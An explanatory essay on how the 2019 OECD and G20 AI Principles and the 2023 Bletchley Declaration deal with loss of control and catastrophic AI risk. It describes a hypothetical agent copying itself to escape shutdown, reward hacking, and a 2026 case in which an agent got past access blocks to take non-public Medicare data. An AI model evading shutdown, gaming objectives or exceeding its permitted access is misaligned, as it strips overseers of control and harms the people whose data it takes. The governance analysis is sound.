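# How international AI principles written before 2023 handled catastrophic and frontier risks

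## What are the OECD and G20 AI Principles and the Bletchley Declaration?

The OECD AI Principles are the first standards for artificial intelligence that governments agreed on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in May 2019 as the core of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Within three weeks, ministers of the G20, then a forum of nineteen large economies and the European Union, adopted the principles almost word for word. Both groups wanted AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe".

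At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a further statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The 2019 documents do not use the word "catastrophic".

Most of the governments at Bletchley had already accepted the earlier safety language. They may have wanted more because that language did not cover the dangers they now had in mind, or because it covered them only in general terms and they wanted to name them openly. Which explanation is right still matters in practice because the 2019 work remains in use. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance.

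### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's governing Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than fifty experts had worked on it over the autumn and winter. The document (hereafter the 2019 text) has a preamble, a set of definitions and two main sections. Section 1 holds the five principles (the 2019 Principles). Most of the duties in them fall on "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in building, deploying or operating an AI system. In outline:

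1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone involved should steer AI towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
3. Transparency and explainability: AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and help them understand and challenge its results.
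4. Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", and AI actors should keep records and manage risks throughout.
5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles.

The OECD divides the "AI system lifecycle" into four phases: design, data and model building; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. An operator may decide to retire the system during the last phase. A duty that applies "throughout" the lifecycle therefore begins before anyone outside the laboratory has used the system.

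Section 2 recommends that governments do five things: invest in AI research and development; foster the infrastructure and data-sharing that AI needs; shape policies that help trustworthy systems move from research into use; prepare workers for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and ways to measure progress.

The Council gave its reasons in the preamble. It expected AI to have uneven effects within and between societies. It had in mind shifts in the economy, competition, jobs and inequality, and also what AI might mean for democracy, human rights, privacy, personal data and digital security. Some of these are grave, but none of them is a matter of mass death. The Council did concede that the implications of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee". What it drew from this was a point about trust, which it saw as a condition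 for people to adopt the technology, and about the need for public debate. It did not call for special precautions against the unforeseen. (The OECD has since revised the text twice, in November 2023 and May 2024.)

### How the G20 took the principles over

G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and annexed the "G20 AI Principles" to their joint statement (G20, 2019). Later that month, G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka. The principles and recommendations match the OECD's except in spelling and punctuation.

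However, according to the line at the head of the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. In diplomatic drafting, governments use "takes note" to acknowledge a text without approving or rejecting it. The G20 therefore supported the principles for AI developers and operators but took no position on the recommendations for governments, including the one on international co-operation.

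The G20 annex also leaves out the OECD's definitions, so its readers have no official definition of who counts as an AI actor or where the lifecycle begins. The OECD Council's instruction to a committee to monitor what countries do and report back within five years is missing as well.

Paragraph 19 of the ministers' statement is the closest the G20 came to listing AI risks. The ministers wrote that AI, "like other emerging technologies, may present societal challenges", and named six: job market upheaval, privacy, security, ethical questions, new digital divides, and the need to build AI capacity. They described the annex as "non-binding" in the same paragraph.

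"Security" is the one item on that list that a reader might stretch to cover large-scale attacks, but the rest of the statement gives little support for that reading. Where the ministers discussed security at length, they wrote about gaps and vulnerabilities that weaken consumers' and businesses' trust in digital technology. They addressed terrorism in paragraph 12, but only as a problem of the internet and social media, and never linked it to AI.

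### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the countries attending agreed the Declaration on the first day, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its opening paragraphs cover the familiar topics of human rights, fairness, transparency, privacy and bias. The governments then addressed "frontier AI", by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models, and some dangerous narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They saw danger in both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers of such systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding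 of the risks and to develop national policies that fit those risks.

### What each text binds a state to do

All three texts are soft law rather than treaties, meaning they are international commitments that carry political weight but no legal force.

The OECD adopted its AI Principles as a Recommendation, not as a Decision, which would have bound its members. According to the OECD's notes to the 2019 text, Recommendations "are not legally binding", but practice gives them "great moral force", and adherents are expected to do their utmost to implement them. A member that does not intend to comply usually abstains when the Council votes. In the current edition, the OECD describes a Recommendation a little more modestly, as a "political commitment" that adherents should do their best to implement. Such commitments can still have considerable influence. On the day of adoption, the OECD (2019)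 cited its Privacy Guidelines, which are also non-binding and underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Bletchley Declaration does not state its own legal status, so its status has to be worked out from general rules. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, held that whether an uncertain text is legal or political depends on what the parties intended, which can be established from the terms, the circumstances and the parties' later behaviour. It added that a declaration of intent has no legal import unless it gives rise to estoppel (roughly, unless another state has relied on it in a way that makes it unfair to go back). Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, written for the UN's International Law Commission, reviewed court judgments and state practice and drew a sharper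 line, under which one international obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty and a non-binding agreement must create no rights or obligations in itself. The Commission is still working on the subject, and Fife (2026) presented it with five draft conclusions in June 2026.

It is hard to find even one such obligation in the Declaration. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they qualify their closest thing to a promise of action on frontier risks with "as appropriate". The UK government called the Declaration a "world-first agreement" in its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), where the technology secretary also said that attendees had signed it. Neither word proves that the Declaration is a treaty, since, as Forteau notes, an agreement need not be one. The countries did make political commitments to keep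 co-operating on frontier AI, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024.

The OECD Recommendation is arguably the firmest of the three, because governments are expected to implement it and an OECD committee must check whether they do. The Bletchley governments used stronger language about danger but created no comparable procedure for checking whether anyone had acted on it.

### Who stands behind which text

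Forty-two countries signed up to the Recommendation in May 2019: the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The news service Agence Europe noted that they included the United States but not China. By December 2023 there were 46 adherents, 38 of them OECD members (OECD, 2024). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-member adherents, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

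The G20 brought in large countries outside the OECD. Six of its nineteen countries had not signed the Recommendation in 2019: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Bletchley list had 28 countries and the EU at the summit, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The comparison below shows how the summit list overlaps with the list of adherents to the Recommendation at the end of 2023.

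| Position | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation and Bletchley | 19 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| G20 Principles and Bletchley, but not the OECD Recommendation | 4 | China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
| Bletchley only | 5 | Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
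| G20 Principles, but not Bletchley | 4 | Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa |

Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 23 had already accepted the 2019 Principles through the OECD or the G20, so a change of membership explains little of the change in language. China and India, for example, supported the clause on robust, secure and safe AI in 2019 and the warning about catastrophic harm in 2023. The absence of four G20 countries from Bletchley is weaker evidence, because the UK government's list of countries "represented" at the summit does not show whether an absent country objected to the text or did not attend.

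### Three terms and a test

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intent. For example, an AI agent running a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines before staff can shut it down, then pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI to help kill or injure large numbers of people, in which the system may do exactly what its user wants. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to work out how to produce and spread a pathogen.

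Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. A pandemic that killed millions would qualify, however it started. The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase without defining it or setting a threshold in deaths or money. Loss of control is not always catastrophic. For example, a trading program that its owners cannot stop for ten minutes might ruin one firm and leave everyone else unharmed.

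A text covers a risk for the purpose of prevention if it meets three conditions. It mentions the risk by name or includes it under a broader term. It states that an identifiable party should act on the risk, which is as much of a duty as soft law can impose. And that duty applies before the harm occurs, because a right to an explanation afterwards does little to help victims of a disaster such as a pandemic.

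Milder risks show that a text can meet some of the three parts without meeting the others. Privacy meets all three under the 2019 Principles, because the fourth principle names it among the risks that AI actors should manage in each phase of the lifecycle. For job losses, the answer depends on the version. Under the OECD text, governments should take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers, but that recommendation is in Section 2, which the G20 only noted, so a country bound only by the G20 version has accepted no such duty. The third principle entitles a person wrongly refused a loan by an automated system to information for challenging the result, but this safeguard starts to work only after the refusal.

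## Did the drafters consider artificial general intelligence and loss of control?

Governments and experts were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control before the OECD drafted its principles. In 2016 Japan proposed to the G7 that humans should be able to control AI systems, and in 2017 a Japanese expert body included the idea in draft guidelines meant for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. The OECD also published a description of AGI that year, defining it as a hypothetical machine able to learn and reason across as many fields as a person. Neither "controllability" nor AGI appears in the OECD's 2019 text.

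### Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7

Japan chaired the G7 in 2016, and its internal affairs minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted the group's technology ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. Two weeks earlier, The Japan Times (2016) reported that she would present eight principles for AI research and call for talks involving the OECD. An AI program had just beaten the world's top Go player. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that some experts expected AI to overtake the human brain by 2045, and that more and more people wanted safeguards against programs "running out of control and harming humans". The article said Japan would probably propose emergency stops for such cases and a way to "correct wrong trains of thought".

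*Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, the handout for the meeting from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, was tamer. The ministry gave each principle a line or two and cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models. The third principle was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", but the ministry did not explain what controllability would require or mention emergency stops.

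Takaichi had human-level AI in mind. In the transcript that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published as *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she twice told reporters that people expected AI to match human intelligence someday. She treated this as a reason to ensure that AI contributes to prosperity, but did not mention danger. The British minister, Ed Vaizey, called her approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles.

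The eight principles were a tentative list that Japan had circulated before the G7 countries reached an agreement. The other countries agreed only that the G7 should lead international discussions aimed at non-binding guidelines for AI research, as Tsuchiya (2018) explained on behalf of the Japanese ministry in *Towards AI Network Society*.

### The principle of controllability

The ministry then convened an advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which met from October 2016 to May 2017 and published its Draft AI R&D Guidelines in July 2017. The draft kept the eight principles and added a ninth, on making AI systems work together. The OECD records in its database of national policies, under *AI R&D Guidelines*, that Japan prepared the draft as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. The OECD gives the third principle as "Developers should pay attention to the controllability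 of AI systems."

That is weaker than the 2016 line. "Ensuring" controllability describes a result, while a developer can pay attention to it and still fail. The 2017 drafters put the substance into their comments on the principle, which Kozuka (2018), in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, summarises:

- Before using a system in real life, developers should carry out verification and validation (roughly, checks that it meets its specification and does what its users need).
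- They should consider human supervision of the system.
- They should consider counter-measures, such as shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.

These steps fit the example of an AI agent that copies itself from a company's servers to outside machines. Advance testing might reveal the tendency, a supervisor might notice the first copy, and cutting the connection might prevent a second. The comments arguably meet all three conditions for covering loss of control, since they deal with the risk under its own heading, address developers, and apply before any harm. But the duty is light, because a developer who considered a shutdown mechanism and decided against it would have done what the drafters asked.

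Other parts of the draft also concern control. In their comments on the new ninth principle, the drafters warned developers that interactions between their system and other AI systems could create unintended risks. Kozuka reads the transparency principle as requiring developers of self-learning systems to make it possible to check, after a system causes harm, how it taught itself to do so. But the drafters wanted to spare developers any "excessive burden", and Kozuka notes that they avoided questions of liability and enforcement altogether.

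Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, gives a rare account of how the wording was chosen. One of the three Japanese committee members he interviewed in 2021 had helped draft the principles. This drafter recalled that the computer scientists in the group expected AI to slip beyond human control one day, while the lawyers insisted that people had to keep control of it. "So we tried to take an abstract and soft law approach", the drafter said, so that experts from different fields could agree. This is one person's memory of events about four years earlier. If it is accurate, the wording is vague because people who took loss of control seriously had argued openly about it.

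### From Japan's draft to the 2019 text

Japan raised the subject directly with the OECD. In October 2017 the two co-hosted a conference on AI policy in Paris, where, according to Kozuka, two members of the Japanese body presented the draft guidelines. That December they organised a session at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in Geneva. *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018) reports that the Japanese vice-minister Masahiko Tominaga listed "the loss of control" there among the risks that countries needed to tackle together. On the same panel Karine Perset, an OECD economist, said that the organisation might work on a high-level, non-binding framework for governments. *AI: Intelligent machines, smart policies* (Digital Watch, 2017) identifies the moderator as Wonki Min, a South Korean deputy minister. Min went on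 to chair the OECD's expert group, which first met less than a year after he heard a government raise loss of control at this session.

The three texts treat human control as follows.

| Text | Wording on human control | Stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's handout, April 2016 | "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans" | No mention |
| Japan's draft guidelines, July 2017 | Developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | Developers should consider shutdown and disconnection (in the comments) |
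| 2019 text | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | An operator may decide to retire a system (in the definition of the lifecycle) |

The National Bureau of Asian Research, in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, says that the OECD's principles reflect Japan's eight, and all three of Wright's interviewees claimed such an influence. This is plausible for most of the list, since transparency, security, safety and accountability all appear in the headings of the 2019 Principles, but controllability does not appear there. The closest idea is the capacity for human determination, which the principle on human-centred values and fairness gives as an example of a safeguard for rights and democratic values. A bank could provide that safeguard by letting a loan officer overrule an automated refusal, even if it had no way to stop a system that acts against its operator's intent.

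The Japanese government was dropping controllability as a heading at about the same time, so the change can't be put down simply to the OECD striking the idea out. Wright lists seven headings in Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a Cabinet Office council published in March 2019, and controllability is not among them. A companion set of principles for users of AI, which the Conference first drafted in 2018, provided only for human intervention "where appropriate".

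### The OECD expert group

The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of delegates from member countries, agreed in May 2018 to set up the AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO). According to the OECD's account of the drafting (2024), the group was to scope principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI", with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. AIGO met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

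*Guidelines for ONE AI members* (OECD, 2024) describes AIGO as an informal group that did the groundwork for a scoping proposal. AIGO did not have the final say, because the committee's delegates were above it and the Council of ambassadors was above them. Any of these bodies could have added or removed a reference to loss of control.

The OECD lists 55 participants, 33 of them from the delegations of 23 countries and the European Commission. Most of these officials worked on the economy, telecommunications, science or digital policy, and none came from a defence ministry. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, took part, but China did not take part. Business representatives included people from IBM and Microsoft. Trade unionists, privacy campaigners and a representative of the engineers' association IEEE also participated, and the invited experts included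 academics from Harvard and MIT and an official from UNESCO.

Two of the invited experts, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI, worked at leading AI laboratories. Japan's two members, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, had led the ministry's 2016 study of networked AI. Kentaro Kotsuki, who contributed but was not a member, came from the ministry's policy research institute, which had run the meetings that produced the 2017 draft. Several people in the group were therefore well placed to raise controllability, but we cannot tell from a list of names whether any of them did.

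### AGI in the companion report

In June 2019, the OECD published a companion report, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, to explain the thinking behind the 2019 Principles. The foreword limits the report's aim to a shared understanding of AI "in the present and near term". The first chapter concentrates on existing applications and those foreseeable over the short to medium term, and leaves out AGI, which it treats as a possible later development.

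Box 1.1 of that chapter distinguishes AGI, which the OECD was setting aside, from narrow AI, which performs a specific task. Even the most advanced systems of the day, such as the Go program AlphaGo, were narrow. AGI, which the OECD calls "hypothetical", would carry learning from one field to another, exercise judgment, and "react to the unexpected in complex environments". The OECD reports that views on AGI vary widely and that experts want discussion of it to be realistic about time scales. But it also reports that experts agree AGI might arrive during the 21st century and "would greatly amplify" the opportunities, risks and challenges of narrow AI.

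So the OECD left out of its analysis a development that it said would make every risk in the book larger. Leaving it out is defensible if the development is decades away and governments need help with problems they already have. It is harder to defend as a reason for taking no precautions, and the box does not discuss which precautions might be sensible.

The OECD took the content of the box from its 2017 *Digital Economy Outlook*, so it had formed this view before AIGO existed. The committee that oversaw AIGO cleared the book for release on 10 April 2019, six weeks before the Council adopted the Recommendation. If the delegates read the book before approving it, they knew that experts considered AGI possible within the century.

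The experts also seem to have looked further ahead than the book did. In November 2018 AIGO set up a subgroup to describe what an AI system is. According to the companion report, the description was meant to suit "short- and long-term time horizons" and to be neutral between technologies. This description informed the definition in the 2019 text. The experts thus wanted a definition that would still work for later, more capable machines, though nobody wrote a principle specifically for such machines.

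### The October 2022 workshop

On 20 October 2022, OECD staff held a closed-door workshop where they asked outside experts about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. This was three and a half years after the Council adopted the Recommendation and about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants could not be quoted by name, so the OECD's summary gives their views collectively.

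Eleven outside experts attended. Four worked at AI companies: Clark at Anthropic, which he had since co-founded; Jade Leung at OpenAI; and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. Others came from organizations concerned with extreme risks, including the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, none of which had a member in AIGO. Nine OECD staff also took part, including Perset, who by then headed the AI unit. The participant list includes no national delegates.

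The participants expected that letting large general-purpose models act directly in the world, for example through the internet, would be an important step towards AGI. They warned that such agents might produce results that conflicted with their users' intentions, and that no robust method existed for aligning a system's outputs with its user's goals or with broader human values. They also pointed to "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on a badly specified objective without doing what its designers wanted. They thought the failures of narrow systems were already small versions of the problems that worried AGI researchers.

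They agreed that future AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", from narrow as well as general systems, and that these merited governments' attention. Because many of the risks grow with capability and use, they wanted governments to act before the risks escalated. The developments they cited were:

- AI in weapons, especially cyber weapons, including the delegation of life-or-death decisions to systems that people cannot adequately interpret
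- mass persuasion and manipulation
- the loss of jobs, perhaps starting with well-paid ones such as programming
- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure such as chemical or nuclear plants
- governments and companies using AI to erode people's autonomy
- overreliance on flawed systems
- a decline in the quality of online data as AI-generated text accumulates

The last item fits oddly with the first, and the list does not include a system that resists correction or shutdown. Loss of control comes up mainly in the discussion of alignment and, less directly, in the discussion of delegating decisions to machines.

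In a note to the list of participants, the OECD describes the workshop as an initial discussion among "experts focused on the long-term risks" and promises broader input later. Such experts could be expected to agree that governments should attend to extreme risks, so their unanimity is not very significant. It is more significant that OECD staff chose to consult them, as part of a wider project on existential risks that was not confined to AI. The organisation later set up a standing Expert Group on AI Futures. The participants praised the 2019 Principles as an achievement of consensus-building. They also advised that it was important to "start discussing" long-term and extreme risks with governments, which suggests that they thought little such discussion had taken place.

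### Why the 2019 text is silent

Tominaga's remarks in Geneva and the OECD's own box on AGI rule out ignorance as an explanation. The other explanations all involve some inference, because none of these documents records a proposal to include loss of control in the 2019 text or a decision to leave it out.

The wish to promote adoption is the best documented of the possible reasons for leaving out a warning about catastrophe. It was in AIGO's remit from the start. When the Council adopted the Recommendation, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said that AI was "fuelling anxieties" and that governments had to ensure people could trust it. Such a warning would have fit poorly in a text meant to calm those anxieties. But it is a guess that this kept the warning out, and the Japanese case is some evidence against it. Kozuka finds that the Japanese drafters also regarded public acceptance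 as essential, and they gave controllability a principle of its own.

AGI is probably absent because the drafters were focused on the near term. The documents establish that focus only for the companion report, though, and the subgroup's attention to long time horizons shows that it did not apply to all of AIGO's work. A near-term focus also explains less about how the drafters treated loss of control, which can happen without AGI. In 2017, the Japanese drafters were writing about shutting down and disconnecting the networked systems they expected to see in use.

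The need for consensus is documented in Japan but only inferred at the OECD. Wright describes the quarrel between computer scientists and lawyers, and also reports that members of the Cabinet Office council considered a principle against military AI but dropped it so that the final principles could win international agreement. The OECD had to satisfy 42 governments, and its drafters may well have made similar calculations. If so, the obstacle was temporary, since many of the same governments accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley four years later.

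The remaining possible explanation is the OECD's economic mandate. The committee in charge dealt with the digital economy, and the officials in AIGO mostly came from ministries with matching briefs, so it would be natural for them to think first of markets, jobs and consumers. No document gives the mandate as a reason for leaving anything out. The mandate also cannot have ruled out the subject entirely, because the AI unit that co-hosted the 2022 workshop on existential risk was still part of the OECD's digital economy division.

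## Could the 2019 safety wording cover loss of control?

A general rule can cover a risk that its drafters never named. A law that requires bridges to be safe, for example, obliges engineers to account for earthquakes even if it never mentions them. Principle 1.4(a), the sentence that opens the 2019 text's principle on robustness, security and safety, is a rule of this kind. It states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and that they should "function appropriately" and avoid any "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and "other adverse conditions".

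The 2019 safety wording could be read broadly to cover loss of control, since a system that its operators cannot stop is not functioning appropriately. But the governments that adopted it did not ask anyone to ensure that people can stop a system, and the OECD explained "safe" with examples of products that a manufacturer can normally recall.

### Principle 1.4(a), phrase by phrase

The most useful phrase for addressing loss of control is "throughout their entire lifecycle." The duty begins before release, so it covers testing and also training, which the OECD's companion report counts as part of model building. A developer could lose control of a system during either. The phases may also repeat, so a company that retrains a released model returns to the first phase and has the same duty there.

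The list of conditions is narrower. Use and misuse are things people do with a system. "Other adverse conditions" is open-ended, but "other" suggests more of the same kind, and the companion report supports that reading. It describes robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions", including digital security risks, and what a system withstands normally comes from outside it. The report's next sentence restates what a safe system is without the open-ended phrase, leaving only normal or foreseeable use or misuse.

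It is also unclear whether training and testing count as "use". In everyday speech, people don't talk about using a model that is only half trained. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, does treat testing as use. It describes a case in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems from a badly configured security test, and it attributes the breach to the models' "use during testing". This is weak evidence, because the entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views.

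The OECD's May 2024 draft definition of an AI incident is a better guide. It refers to "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, according to *OECD incident report* (2024), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. Listing development and malfunction separately suggests that the OECD did not think "use" clearly included them.

"Function appropriately" is undefined, so it is the phrase most open to interpretation. In ordinary English it would exclude a system that ignores its operators. The companion report offers a narrower standard. Its approach to risk management starts by defining a system's objectives and functions, and the OECD observes that in practice people judge systems more often by accuracy or efficiency than by safety. A system can score well on such measures by gaming them, a problem that experts raised as "reward hacking" at the OECD's 2022 workshop.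 If "appropriately" means scoring well on the chosen measures, the clause does not cover some of the behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

The last phrase permits some risk, since only an "unreasonable" one breaches the clause. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, an OECD web page on the reasons for the principle, notes that consumer protection and similar laws already identify unreasonable safety risks. So the OECD took its standard from the law on consumer goods, but it leaves governments to determine how far such laws "apply to AI systems".

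### "Safe" as product safety

The companion report makes the link to consumer goods much plainer. The OECD opens its discussion of safety with products that contain AI, from robots and driverless cars to smart appliances and home security systems. It then says, in almost the same words as principle 1.4(a), that these "products" must not pose unreasonable safety risk in normal or foreseeable use or misuse. The OECD's Working Party on Consumer Product Safety was also among the bodies whose work informed the book's chapter on OECD case studies of AI applications.

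The examples describe hazards of ordinary products. A self-driving car might hit a child who runs across the street, or misread a stop sign that someone has altered with a sticker. Hackers might take over a connected car or home appliance and change its settings remotely. In the hacking example, the owner loses control to another person, so the machine is still under human control.

The OECD then poses four questions for policymakers: how to make sure that products are safe, who should be liable for harm, which rule of liability should apply, and how to enforce the law and prove a defect. Most of this concerns what happens after an accident. For example, the OECD discusses a 1985 European directive that makes producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. The word "controllability", which Japan had used for one of its principles, appears here in a minor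 point about who pays for harm. Some people had called for the makers of driverless cars to bear strict liability based on "the controllability of risk", because a mere passenger cannot be at fault.

The OECD recognised that product safety law fits AI imperfectly. Such law tends to regulate "finished" hardware, whereas some AI software keeps learning throughout its lifecycle, and some products make and carry out decisions with little or no human input. At the start of the same chapter, the OECD warns that certain machine-learning systems "may even change their own behaviour in unforeseen ways". This warning is close to the worry about loss of control, but the OECD includes it among the features of AI that affect transparency and accountability, not in its discussion of safety.

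These examples don't limit the clause to cars and kitchen appliances, because governments adopted the Recommendation, not the book, and chose the general term "AI systems" where the book has "products". The examples are still good evidence of what the OECD meant by "safe" in 2019. They also show that the standard, borrowed from product safety law, assumes a manufacturer can recall a dangerous product and a regulator can order the recall. If people have lost control of an AI system, they cannot recall it.

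### The case that the words reach loss of control

Just before the principles, the OECD Council states that they are "complementary" and should "be considered as a whole". Anyone arguing for wide coverage can therefore rely on the other principles as well as the safety clause.

Together, the provisions cover much of the problem of loss of control. The duty begins with design, so it applies before a system is released. A system that resists correction does not function appropriately, even if it performs its task well. If it could also hurt people, the risk is surely unreasonable, since no regulator would approve a car that could override its driver's attempts to brake.

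Principle 1.2(b), part of the principle on human-centred values and fairness, adds something closer to a control measure. AI actors should implement "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination". A bank meets this by letting a loan officer overrule the software, but "determination" is broad enough to include deciding whether a system should keep running. The words "such as" also make human determination only one example of a safeguard, so an off switch could be another. The safeguards have a broad purpose too, which is to support the duty to respect human rights and the rule of law throughout the lifecycle. A system beyond anyone's control could violate both.

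The definition of the lifecycle also supports reading the safety wording to cover loss of control, because it includes the operator's option to retire a system. The OECD's companion report describes people continuously assessing a system's effects, "both intended and unintended", and retiring it if necessary. A decision to retire a system has little effect if the system can keep running anyway, so the definition arguably assumes that people keep the power to switch it off.

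The OECD added the words "consistent with the state of art" to principle 1.2(b) and to the clauses on transparency, traceability and accountability, but not to the duty in principle 1.4(a) that systems be safe. A developer therefore cannot excuse an unsafe system by saying that nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. The difference could matter a great deal, since the 2022 workshop participants thought that no robust method existed for aligning advanced systems.

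On this reading, the 2019 text meets all three conditions for covering a risk. Loss of control falls under a broader term, the Council calls on AI actors to implement the principles, and the duty applies before any harm occurs. The OECD's stated aim also supports this reading, because it wanted a standard flexible enough "to stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field, and a text limited to the AI systems of 2019 would fit poorly with that aim.

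### The case against

The first difficulty is how the 2019 text defines an AI system. Under the definition, it is a machine that can serve "human-defined objectives" by producing outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect physical or digital surroundings. The system may have "varying levels of autonomy", but its objectives come from people. A system pursuing a goal that nobody set does not fit this definition well. Someone could even argue that it is not an AI system under the text, and that the principles therefore stop applying to it when they are most needed.

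That conclusion goes too far. The definition depends on what a system "can" do for objectives that people define, and a system does not lose that ability when it starts to pursue something else. Its developers will also have set objectives at the start, because the OECD counts this as part of planning and design. The real weakness is that the drafters had no term for a gap between the objectives people define and those a system actually pursues. They treated the objectives as given, and so did not ask anyone to check whether a system had acquired different ones. (The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" when it revised the definition in 2023.)

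A second objection is that Principle 1.4(a) is about how a system responds to its users and surroundings, while in loss of control the hazard comes from the system itself, possibly in mild conditions and with a well-meaning user. This objection has some force, but the principle lists normal use as one of its conditions, and an agent that acts against its operator during an ordinary task has failed in normal use, whatever the cause. The objection is stronger for a model still in training, which may have no user at all.

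The most serious difficulty is that the text contains no duty to keep a system under control. Nobody has to make sure that people can stop it, or to halt training when control is in doubt. The drafters could have written such a duty, since the comments on Japan's controllability principle had already mentioned shutdown and disconnection. The provisions that seem to fill the gap do so only in part:

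- Human determination in principle 1.2(b) has to be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. If no reliable way to control a very capable system exists, the duty shrinks to whatever is available. In the companion report, the OECD discusses keeping a human "in the loop" mainly for decisions about people, such as criminal sentencing, credit, education and hiring. In each case the software produces a result and a person decides what to do with it. An agent that acts thousands of times an hour does not wait for that.
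- The reference to retirement describes what an operator may decide. It does not oblige anyone to be able to carry the decision out. The OECD states in the companion report that its lifecycle framework does not "propose prescriptive actions". Retirement also belongs to the operation phase, and the definition has no equivalent for a system in training.
- In Section 2, the Council asks governments to consider providing a "controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested". This is the nearest thing in the text to containment. But its purpose is to help systems move quickly from research into use, and the G20 only took note of it.

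The 2019 text arguably covers loss of control as an outcome to avoid, but it leaves out the measures that would prevent it. This omission matters in soft law, where no court will work out the details. A conscientious developer could infer from the word "safe" that it needs an off switch, supervision and a rule for pausing, but a less careful one could skip all three and still maintain that its system was reasonably safe. In 2024 the OECD added a clause on overriding AI systems, which suggests it no longer thought the general wording was enough.

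### The Medicare portal breach of June 2026

A recent case shows how the wording applies to an actual AI agent. In June 2026 an agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website during what should have been an ordinary task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one health body, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

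The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and that officials knew of no personal Medicare information it had reached. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the event happened "during internal training and evaluation".

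According to Information Age, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as quoted in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026).

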